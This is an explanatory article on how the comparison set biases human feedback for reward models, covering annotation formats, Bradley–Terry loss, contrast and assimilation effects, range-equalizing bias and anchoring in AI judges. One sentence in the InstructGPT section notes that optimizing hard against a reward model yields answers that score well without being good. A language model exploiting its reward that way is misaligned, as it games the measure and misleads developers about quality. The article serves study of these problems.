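# How the comparison set changes human feedback used to train reward models

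## How do human judgments become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation is clear. People read too slowly to judge the hundreds of thousands of answers a training run produces, so developers collect a limited number of judgments and fit a second model, called a reward model, to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how well people would like the answer. Developers then train the language model using these numbers in place of human judgments.

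Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, are mostly paid contractors. They rarely see an answer on its own. The screen also shows one other answer, or sometimes eight, and the annotator has often worked through other prompts that day. The reward model, however, scores one answer at a time. Whether this mismatch does any harm depends on what the annotators saw and on the fitting procedure's assumptions about it.

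### From a prompt to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out the pipeline that much later work has followed. The OpenAI team used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from their models, asked contractors to rank them, and fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scored each answer the language model wrote, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 256,000 answers. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because a reward model is only an approximation, and optimizing hard enough against it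 produces answers that score well without being good.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, because an answer's gain in score must outweigh the penalty.

New human data is expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and notes that many teams avoid the cost by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. For example, the reinforcement learning stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes all its rewards from a published reward model and collects no new human labels. So the working conditions of one group of annotators can affect language models whose developers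 never hired an annotator.

### What the annotator sees

The simplest format is the single rating. The annotator reads a prompt and one answer, then scores the answer, commonly from 1 to 5. The thumbs-up button in a chat application is a rating with only two levels. The screen need not show a competing answer, but the annotator still needs some idea of what a 4 looks like, which comes from the written guidelines or the answers they saw earlier.

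In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces add a tie button. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left it out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences.

Many projects also ask how strong the preference is, using the same screen with more answer options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first answered "much better", and 58.6% of the time where they had answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but it gives a sense of how inconsistent these judgments are even before context is considered. Developers use the strength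 ratings differently. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) turns each vote into a number from −2 to +2 and trains on the average. Anthropic's early work, as Lambert describes it, collected eight levels of preference and then reduced them to a win or loss.

The last common format is a ranking of several answers, and InstructGPT is the standard historical example. Contractors first gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts. They then ranked all four to nine answers to the prompt from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. Ranking is efficient because each ranking yields many pairs, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

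People can also pick only their favourite answer, which takes less work than ranking them all. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trains reward models on one dataset of each kind. In the PRISM dataset, users scored several answers from 1 to 100, which gives an order and a margin for every pair. In the Community dataset, users picked the best of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown.

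Current datasets often combine formats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Each sample has a prompt and two answers from two different models in a pool of 17, and three to five people judged it independently. The annotator rates each answer on five 5-point scales (correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness) and then chooses one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie. A separate option covers pairs in which neither answer is valid. The developers keep the three verdicts that agree most, average them and round the result. They discard the sample if even those three differ widely, and they leave it out of reward model training if the average rounds to zero.

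Under the guidelines, annotators must justify each helpfulness rating in writing without mentioning the other answer, presumably so that they rate each answer on its own merits. But they still have both answers in front of them and will soon have to choose between them.

### Two ways to fit the score

Ratings and choices call for different training losses. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's current output fits the data, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives answer A. (It depends on the prompt as well, which the notation leaves out.)

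For ratings the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(A) − human rating)²

Suppose an annotator gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 2, and the model currently predicts 3.2 and 2.5. The errors are 0.8 and 0.5, their squares are 0.64 and 0.25, and the loss is the average of the squares, 0.445. If training moves the predictions to 3.6 and 2.2, the loss falls to 0.10. When several ratings of one answer differ, the prediction with the lowest loss is their average.

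For choices the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than language models. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. It has long served to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each competitor has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between them:

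P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a wide gap gives something close to 0 or 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the annotator actually made. (Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the log-likelihood of the data.)

If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as large. Over many choices, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance matches the share of annotators who prefer A.

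The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Because the data therefore can't determine the zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. They applied the same pairwise loss to rankings by splitting each ranking into pairs and averaging the loss over them. At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. Keeping each prompt's pairs together during training prevented the overfitting.

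Wang, Bukharin and colleagues weight the loss by the strength of the preference, multiplying it by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" verdict for A in the example above therefore adds 1.11 to the loss instead of 0.37. They also trained models on the same prompts and answers with either this weighted Bradley–Terry loss or regression on helpfulness ratings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, regression reached 93.0% and the weighted Bradley–Terry loss 92.7%. The two methods performed about equally well on this evidence, and the best results came from training with one and then the other.

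### What a fixed score leaves out

Both losses assume that an answer has one score, whatever the annotator judged it against. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain this assumption for the Bradley–Terry case in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer to a given prompt has a fixed value. Each annotator adds a personal deviation, positive or negative, to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two deviations follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the result is the sigmoid formula. Annotators can disagree and be inconsistent under this model, but the deviation depends only on the prompt, the answer and the annotator, not on the answer shown beside it or the answers judged before it. Squared error likewise treats a rating as a fixed value plus noise.

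The comparison set is everything an annotator judges an answer against: the other answers on the screen, the items seen earlier and any reference examples in the guidelines.

Researchers usually can't detect the problem from the data alone. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so nobody learns how it would have fared against other answers. Having several annotators judge the same pair helps account for personal taste, but they all see the same two answers.

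When more than two answers appear together, the assumption of a fixed score takes a stricter and better-known form, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the relative odds of A and B stay the same whatever else is on offer. This follows from the natural extension of Bradley–Terry, which makes each answer's chance of being the favourite proportional to e^r, where r is its score. Dividing A's chance by B's cancels out every other answer and leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)). Fang and colleagues note that critics often call IIA too restrictive, and that people still use it because it makes the mathematics tractable.

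A three-option example from Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, shows what the critics have in mind. A language model has to guess a person's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so between the answers "dog" and "cat" the split is 50–50. Now add a third answer, "feline". Under IIA the odds of "dog" against "cat" must stay at one to one, and since "feline" is worth as much as "cat", each answer gets a third. But dog lovers have no reason to change their choice. They still make up half the population, while the cat lovers divide between two words for the same animal:

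| Answers shown | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Three answers, if IIA holds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three answers, with real dog and cat lovers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The odds of "dog" against "cat" have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody has changed their mind. IIA can fail in pooled data just because people differ, so its failure does not prove that the extra answer changed anyone's judgment.

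The assumption that each response has one fixed score still applies when annotators see only pairs. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score gap in each pair is 0.8. The gap between A and C must then be 1.6, which means A should beat C 83% of the time, but annotators may choose A at a different rate.

Some recent reward models score answers by comparing them with each other. Nvidia trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on the HelpSteer3 data. It takes two answers at once, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and then scores both. Reinforcement learning uses 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the reward model, so the developers arrange the answers in a ring, compare each with the next, and average the two scores each answer receives. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all the pairs. With either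 method, an answer's reward can depend on the other answers it is compared with, so the reward stage now has its own comparison set. The inputs still don't include what the human annotator had been reading beforehand.

Four features of the annotator's situation could change their judgment of the same answer. If one of them does so systematically, a model that gives each answer a fixed score can only treat the change as noise or as a difference in quality.

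- The previous item. A mediocre answer may look worse straight after an excellent one, or may borrow some of its shine.
- The range of the batch, meaning the group of items that one annotator judges in one sitting. Somebody who sees only good answers may still spread the marks from 1 to 5.
- The scale format. A rating and a forced choice are different questions, and they sometimes put the same two answers in a different order.
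- The alternatives shown. A third answer on the screen may change which of the other two looks better.

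## Does the item seen just before change the next rating?

Suppose an annotator rates answers from 1 to 5, one at a time, and sees an average answer right after an excellent one. On its own, the average answer would get a 3. If the excellent answer has raised the annotator's standards, the average one gets a 2. This is a contrast effect, in which a judgment moves away from the previous item. The annotator might instead start from the 5 they have just given, adjust down too little and settle on a 4. This is assimilation, in which a judgment moves towards the previous item.

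Because of the gambler's fallacy, an annotator who expects about half the items to deserve a "yes" and has just answered "yes" three times may feel that a "no" is due and give it to a borderline item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, cite evidence of this fallacy in loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

Researchers often look for these effects in the correlation between successive ratings. When items come in random order, the quality of one doesn't predict the quality of the next, so an annotator who judges each item on its merits should produce no correlation. Contrast makes the correlation negative, and assimilation makes it positive. The gambler's fallacy also makes it negative, so a negative correlation alone isn't enough to identify contrast.

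A positive correlation between consecutive ratings has other possible explanations as well. Some annotators rate generously and others strictly, so pooling their data produces a positive correlation even if the previous item has no effect on the next rating. Tired annotators may also stop deliberating and repeat themselves. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling sentiment. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 items in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. An experiment that controls which item the annotator sees just before the rating avoids these problems.

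### Rating an agent after a better or worse one

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran such an experiment with computer agents that play Atari video games. They recruited 900 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 150 in each of six trials. Each worker watched two recorded games and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second video, the target, showed an agent of middling skill, with 40 to 60% of a state-of-the-art agent's score. The first video showed either a weak agent (10% of that score), another middling one or a strong one (100%). In most trials the workers could not see the game score.

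There was a contrast effect in all three games, Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. Workers who had just watched the weak agent rated the target higher than the control group did, and workers who had just watched the strong agent rated it lower. All six differences were statistically significant. Estimated from the reported test statistics, a random worker from the weak-agent group would rate the target higher than a random control participant roughly 66 to 69% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no effect. A random control participant would rate it higher than a random worker from the strong-agent group roughly 63 to 66% of the time.

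The groups were fairly small. After Ramesh and colleagues removed workers who failed a comprehension check, the reported groups had 31 to 41 people each, 658 in total. The control rating is also a slightly imperfect baseline, because it comes from the first video the control group watched, while the other groups saw the target video second. But a general tendency to rate second videos higher or lower would have moved both groups' ratings in the same direction, and they moved in opposite directions.

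The other three trials used only Pong and varied the conditions. In one, workers could see the game score. The weak agent still clearly raised the target's rating, but the strong agent's effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.069). Showing an objective score may give some protection against contrast, at least with a strong agent.

The last two trials replaced the original target, taken from 40% of the way through training, with agents that had trained for longer. With a target from 60%, the contrast effect appeared again in both directions. With a target from 80%, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suspect that workers could hardly tell this target from the strong agent. That would explain why the strong agent stopped affecting the target's ratings, but the weak agent should still have looked bad by comparison. Perhaps this target's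 ratings were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The separate comparisons with the control group only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054 for the weak agent and about 0.063 for the strong one), so the trial is poor evidence that the effect disappears.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found a similar pattern. People trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. When the dog had behaved badly before, people tended to give positive feedback for a step that otherwise got negative feedback. This result fits contrast, but it fits deliberate teaching equally well, because a trainer might reward the step on purpose to encourage progress.

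These experiments show that contrast can occur when people rate AI behaviour one item at a time, but they are a weaker guide to how large the effect is in language-model feedback. The Atari workers had no evaluation guidelines and rated only two items, and the researchers chose first videos that showed very high or very low skill. Language-model annotators work through long batches with written guidelines, and each prompt calls for a different kind of answer.

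### Simulated training with a shrinking reward

Ramesh and colleagues then asked what this kind of feedback would do to an agent that learns from it. No people took part in this step. The agent learned from the game's own reward, multiplied by a damping factor L:

simulated reward = L(best score so far) × game reward

The factor starts at 1 and falls as the agent's best score rises, much as a trainer might become harder to please. The researchers tried linear and exponential falls, and changed the factor once halfway through training, every 2 million steps, or every time the agent set a new best score. Training lasted 10 million steps, and the table gives the average score over the last million.

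| When the factor changed, and how | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no damping) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Halfway, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Every 2M steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Every new best, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Halfway, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2M steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
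| Every new best, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

Ramesh and colleagues found that contrast effects reduce performance by up to 98%, with the largest drop in Breakout, from 24.2 to 0.3. They concluded more generally that agents learn worse when the trainer's standards change more often or more steeply, but that infrequent changes do little harm.

The table supports only part of this. Exponential damping lowered the final score in all 12 runs, but linear damping beat the undamped baseline in 7 of its 12 runs, including all four with a single change halfway. In Beam Rider, linear damping more than doubled the score. Even a single exponential change lowered the Breakout score to 0.4. More frequent changes did not always do more damage. Among the exponential runs in Beam Rider, the agent did best when the factor changed most often. The table gives no measure of spread, so luck may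 account for some of these differences.

A bigger problem is that the researchers assumed the damping curves instead of fitting them to the human data. Their trials measured how one video shifts the rating of the next, but not how fast a trainer's standards rise over a long training run or whether those standards ever relax. In the simulation they can't relax, because a best score never goes down, but the real workers became more generous after watching a weak agent.

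It's also not obvious why damping should hurt. While the damping factor stays constant, multiplying every reward by it doesn't change which way of playing is best. (Pong is an exception, because the simulated trainer also punished mistakes more heavily as the agent improved.) The poor scores probably depend a good deal on how this learning algorithm responds to small or changing rewards.

The 98% figure is unlikely to apply to language models. Their developers usually collect human judgments before reinforcement learning starts, so the human trainers don't become stricter during the reinforcement learning.

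### Successive labels in crowdsourced text data

Mathur and colleagues looked for sequence effects in existing datasets of text labels, which are closer to language-model feedback than Atari videos are. They fitted this regression:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × gold label + noise

The gold label is a trusted answer for the current item, usually from an expert. It controls for the item's real quality, so β₁ measures how the worker's current label varies with their previous one. If workers judge each item only on its own quality, β₁ is zero.

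Two of the tasks had only two possible answers, and in both, the odds of a given answer were lower when the worker had just given that answer than when they had just given the other one. The odds were about 17% lower in textual entailment, where workers decided whether one sentence follows from another (logistic regression coefficient β₁ = −0.192), and about 40% lower in event ordering, where they decided which of two events happened first (β₁ = −0.511). Both figures exclude workers who gave every item the same label. With those workers included, the event-ordering coefficient was positive (0.198, not significant), so careless work can hide the effect.

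Mathur and colleagues attribute the negative coefficients to either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For event ordering, the gambler's fallacy seems more likely, because it is hard to see how one pair of events could raise the standard for the next. Event ordering has the same form as a pairwise comparison of answers, so an annotator who has chosen the left-hand answer several times in a row might also feel that the right-hand one is due. If the interface places the answers at random, this habit adds noise without favouring either answer.

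Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a reference translation's meaning the machine's version kept, and at least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 items. Even after Mathur and colleagues rescaled each worker's scores to remove differences between generous and strict raters, the coefficient was positive: 0.030 for the most reliable workers and 0.192 for workers who had failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last, which suggests that they were still learning to use the scale at the start.

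The coefficient of 0.03 is small, but in the same data, translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order and so shared the same bias.

The true effect probably lies between these estimates. The coefficient is too small because the gold score averaged ratings from workers who saw the translations in the same order, so it included some of the bias. The 0.18 gap may be too large because it doesn't control for the quality of the current translation, and in a fixed order, better translations may have happened to follow good ones.

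Sequence effects like these should mostly cancel out when researchers average over many sentences to compare whole translation systems. But they remain in the scores of individual translations, and Mathur and colleagues warn against training automatic metrics on such scores. They suggest giving every worker a different random order. A reward model has much the same problem, because it learns from judgments of individual answers.

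Not every dataset showed an effect. Mathur and colleagues found no significant correlation for any single emotion when workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Six other ratings came between one rating of anger and the next, which may have been enough to remove the effect. The dataset was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

Labels can also drift over a whole batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the US. Each person labelled 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The researchers used five screen layouts, and the decline was significant in five of the ten combinations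 of layout and label.

Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause. People might also have become used to offensive tweets, so later ones seemed milder, which would be a slow form of contrast. The data can't show which explanation is right, because everyone who annotated a batch saw it in the same order, and the tweet before any given tweet never varied.

### Why the direction differs between tasks

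The answer format is one possible reason. With two options, people can easily form an expectation about the right mix of answers, and the gambler's fallacy depends on such an expectation. With a 100-point slider and few instructions, people are unsure what a 60 means, so the score they just gave is a convenient reference. This would also explain why the translation effect faded with practice.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Atari workers also gave ratings and showed contrast. Their scale had only five steps, each with a verbal label, so they may have had less need to rely on the previous score. But contrast may also occur on a 100-point slider. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row,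 they had perhaps started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is one person's impression, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect.

The similarity of neighbouring items may also matter. Mathur and colleagues expect assimilation when annotators focus on what two items have in common. The machine translations all came from newswire and appeared in random order, so neighbouring items were probably often fairly similar. Ramesh and colleagues instead paired a middling agent with a very weak or very strong one, so the difference was obvious.

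Finally, the studies measured different things. Ramesh and colleagues changed the previous item itself, while Mathur and colleagues used the previous score, which also reflects the worker's mood and attention. If a worker is lenient for ten minutes, consecutive scores are positively correlated even without assimilation.

None of these studies varied the format or the similarity of neighbouring items while keeping the items the same, so the explanations remain guesses. This matters because a developer who corrected for contrast in data that contained assimilation would make the bias worse.

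### Tests on language-model answers

The most direct test so far comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They did not find that people vote more harshly after seeing strong models, as they would if contrast carried over from one vote to the next. They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The platform chooses the models, so a voter has no control over how strong the previous pair was.

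This is good evidence against a large contrast effect on that platform, but the conditions differ from paid rating work. The test uses the previous models' general strength, and a strong model can still give a poor answer. Voters also write their own prompts and always have two answers to compare. Finally, two chatbots rarely differ as much as an Atari agent at 10% of the top score and one at 100%.

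Over longer periods, the voters did become stricter. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became stricter, which a change in the site's audience can't explain. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. People seem to have compared the answers with months of experience, and a correlation between successive votes wouldn't show this.

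The choice between the two answers was more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Higher standards make both answers look worse without necessarily changing which one voters prefer.

Few other tests of this kind are possible with existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets usually don't record what the annotator had seen earlier. Timestamps are often available, but without reliable annotator IDs researchers can't reconstruct the order in which each person worked.

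AI judges are easier to test than human annotators, and developers increasingly use them instead. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the new verdict towards them by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. Five earlier questions had as much influence as fifty. This resembles assimilation, and Temkit describes it as conformity throughout, but the paper's formula would give conformity a positive score and the reported average is negative.

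Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a related effect with a single answer. They showed AI judges a low, randomly chosen score, presented as an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight models then gave scores up to 0.7 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale. The judges were reacting to that score and a note that the answer was a revision, not to a previous item. Developers can prevent both effects by leaving earlier scores out of the prompt and starting a fresh conversation for each item, which they can't do with a human annotator.

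## Does the range of quality in a batch change what a rating means?

If an annotator spreads a batch of good answers over the whole scale, the weakest gets a 1 or a 2, although the same answer might have received a 4 in a batch of poor ones. Researchers who run listening tests call this tendency range-equalizing bias. Mathur and colleagues suggest showing each annotator the items in a different random order, so that the same neighbour doesn't always affect an item's rating. Shuffling doesn't remove range-equalizing bias, though, because the batch still contains the same items.

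Much of the best evidence comes from speech synthesis, where listeners rate recordings of artificial voices one at a time from 1 to 5. The average of their ratings is called the mean opinion score (MOS). Psychologists had already spent decades studying how the range of items in a batch affects ratings, using simpler material such as the size of squares and the sweetness of lemonade. Their theories roughly predict how far an item's rating should move when the rest of the batch changes.

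### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci introduced in 1965, treats a rating as a compromise between two quantities. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci writes it as a weighted average:

judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item in the batch to 1 for the best. F is its position in the ranking, also from 0 to 1. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is often about 0.5 when people judge physical quantities. On a 1-to-5 scale, the rating is 1 + 4 × judgment.

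Suppose answers have a true quality between 0 and 10, and one annotator gets five answers with qualities 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The answer of quality 7 is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 9, so R is 0.75. It is better than three of the other four answers, so F is also 0.75, and the rating is 4.0. A second annotator gets answers with qualities 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The answer of quality 7 is now two-fifths of the way from 5 to 10, so R is 0.4, and it is better than two of the other four, so F is 0.5. With w = 0.5, the judgment is 0.45 and the rating is 2.8.

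| True quality | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in the first batch | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | – | 4.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Rating in the second batch | – | – | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The second batch has a higher average quality than the first (7.4 versus 5), but its average rating is almost the same (2.96 versus 3.0). Under this theory, the average rating depends on where the items fall within their batch's range, not on how good they are. It is above the middle of the scale if most items are near the top of the range, and below it if most are near the bottom.

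Parducci tested this by having participants turn over cards to win small sums and rate each win from 1 ("very dissatisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying"). One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly sums near the top of that range. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly sums near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the mean rating was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average rating as high as 4.5. The formula with w = 0.5 predicts mean ratings of 4.5 and 3.5.

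Parducci also calculates that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower the average rating from 4.5 to 4.0, because all the other wins would look smaller. By the same logic, a few outstanding answers could lower the average rating of a batch.

The effect also appears in judgments of things other than money. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments on squares, sweetness, numbers and similar material. Across these comparisons, the rating of an item near the middle of the range differed between the two contexts by 11 to 42% of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, that would be about 0.4 to 1.7 points.

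Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, drops the range and keeps only the rank. As Brown and Matthews explain in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness*, the theory assumes that people draw a sample of comparison items from memory, from what is in front of them, or from both. The value of an item is the share of the sample that it beats:

value = number of worse items / (number of worse items + number of better items)

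Someone who thinks of two people who earn less than them and three who earn more would value their wage at 2/5.

If the sample is the rest of the batch, this theory predicts a rating of 4.0 for the answer of quality 7 in the first batch and 3.0 in the second. Range-frequency theory predicts similar ratings for evenly spread batches like these, but the two theories differ more when the spread is uneven. In a batch with qualities 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the answer of quality 7 beats only one of the other four, so a rating based on rank alone would be 2.0. Range-frequency theory predicts 2.8 because the answer is much better than the worst one.

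### Narrowing the range in listening tests

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, narrowed the range of quality in an existing set of recordings step by step. In the original test, 304 listeners had rated 187 systems together, covering more than a decade of speech synthesis and including some natural human speech. Cooper and Yamagishi sorted the systems by these ratings and ran four new tests on roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%.

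They recruited 200 new listeners, all native English speakers, and nobody took part in more than one test. When a test had fewer systems, each listener heard more recordings of each one, so everybody rated about 180 recordings. The table gives the main results. The last two columns cover only the 11 best systems, which appeared in every test.

| Test | Systems | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's MOS | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test |
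|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| Top 50% | 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Top 6% | 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. The lowest-rated of the 11 lost 1.28 points, the largest fall in any of the tests. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and the largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. Range-frequency theory predicts roughly this pattern, because removing the worst items raises the bottom of the range and leaves the top unchanged.

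Cooper and Yamagishi picked the top systems by their original ratings, which could explain part of the fall. A system whose original ratings were high by chance was more likely to be picked, and then to score lower when rated again. They suspect this happened to the system that lost 1.28 points, which had also been the worst synthetic voice in the 12% test. But each system had 304 original ratings, so if single ratings vary by about one point, chance would typically move a system's average by only about 0.06 points. Stricter listeners don't explain the fall well either, since they should have marked down the best systems too.

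The narrow tests were better at telling good systems apart. Among the 55 possible pairs of the top 11 systems, the number with a significant difference rose from 2 to 25. More data doesn't fully explain the increase, because the top 50% test had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found 11 such pairs. The correction for multiple comparisons may have helped, since it gets stricter as the number of pairs grows. The original test had 17,391 pairs, and the paper does not specify whether the correction covered all of them. Still, listeners who no longer need the low marks for terrible voices can plausibly use them for smaller differences. Cooper and Yamagishi recommend a narrow range to researchers who want to separate similar systems, but warn that a quite good system may then get a low score.

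The fall in rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.31 is harder to interpret. It could mean that the range changes which voices people prefer. Cooper and Yamagishi favour a simpler explanation, that the original test was too coarse to rank the best systems. The only systems that changed places were ones that hadn't differed significantly in the original test, and the two pairs that had differed kept their order. This doesn't explain everything, because new listeners in the top 50% test reproduced the original order better than they should have if it were mostly noise. Perhaps people attend to different details once all the voices are good. But with only 11 systems, the correlation is imprecise, and chance could account for a good part of the decline.

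### Did listeners keep an absolute standard?

Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners showed range-equalizing bias, stretching their ratings, but kept some absolute sense of quality. In the narrow tests, most ratings were still near the top of the scale, with a tail towards 1, even though listeners had not heard the worst voices.

The skew is evidence that ratings don't depend only on rank. In any batch without ties, each rank occurs exactly once, so the ranks are evenly spread whether the batch is full of excellent voices or terrible ones. If listeners turned ranks directly into ratings, each of the five marks would be about equally common and the average would always be close to 3.

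Explanations other than an absolute standard are also possible. Five of the 11 systems in the smallest test were natural speech, so the recordings were probably bunched near the top of their range. Range-frequency theory then predicts mostly high ratings, even from listeners with no memory of anything worse. If listeners couldn't tell the natural voices apart, ties could also produce some skew under a rank-based account. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described some synthetic voices as artificial or discontinuous and so gave listeners an idea of a bad voice that the test didn't contain.

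Decision by sampling can also account for ratings of a skewed batch if some of the comparison items come from memory. Most people have heard synthetic voices worse than the ones in the top 6%, and a good recording ranks above all of those worse voices. Brown and Matthews add that some items are easier to remember than others. In their example, a person judges a wage of 20 among wages of 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25. Its relative rank is 0.5, and its position in the range is 0.75. The three higher wages are close together and easy to confuse in memory. If each of them has only a 50% chance of entering the sample, the relative rank becomes 3/4.5, or 0.67, which looks like a compromise between range and rank even though the person compared only ranks.

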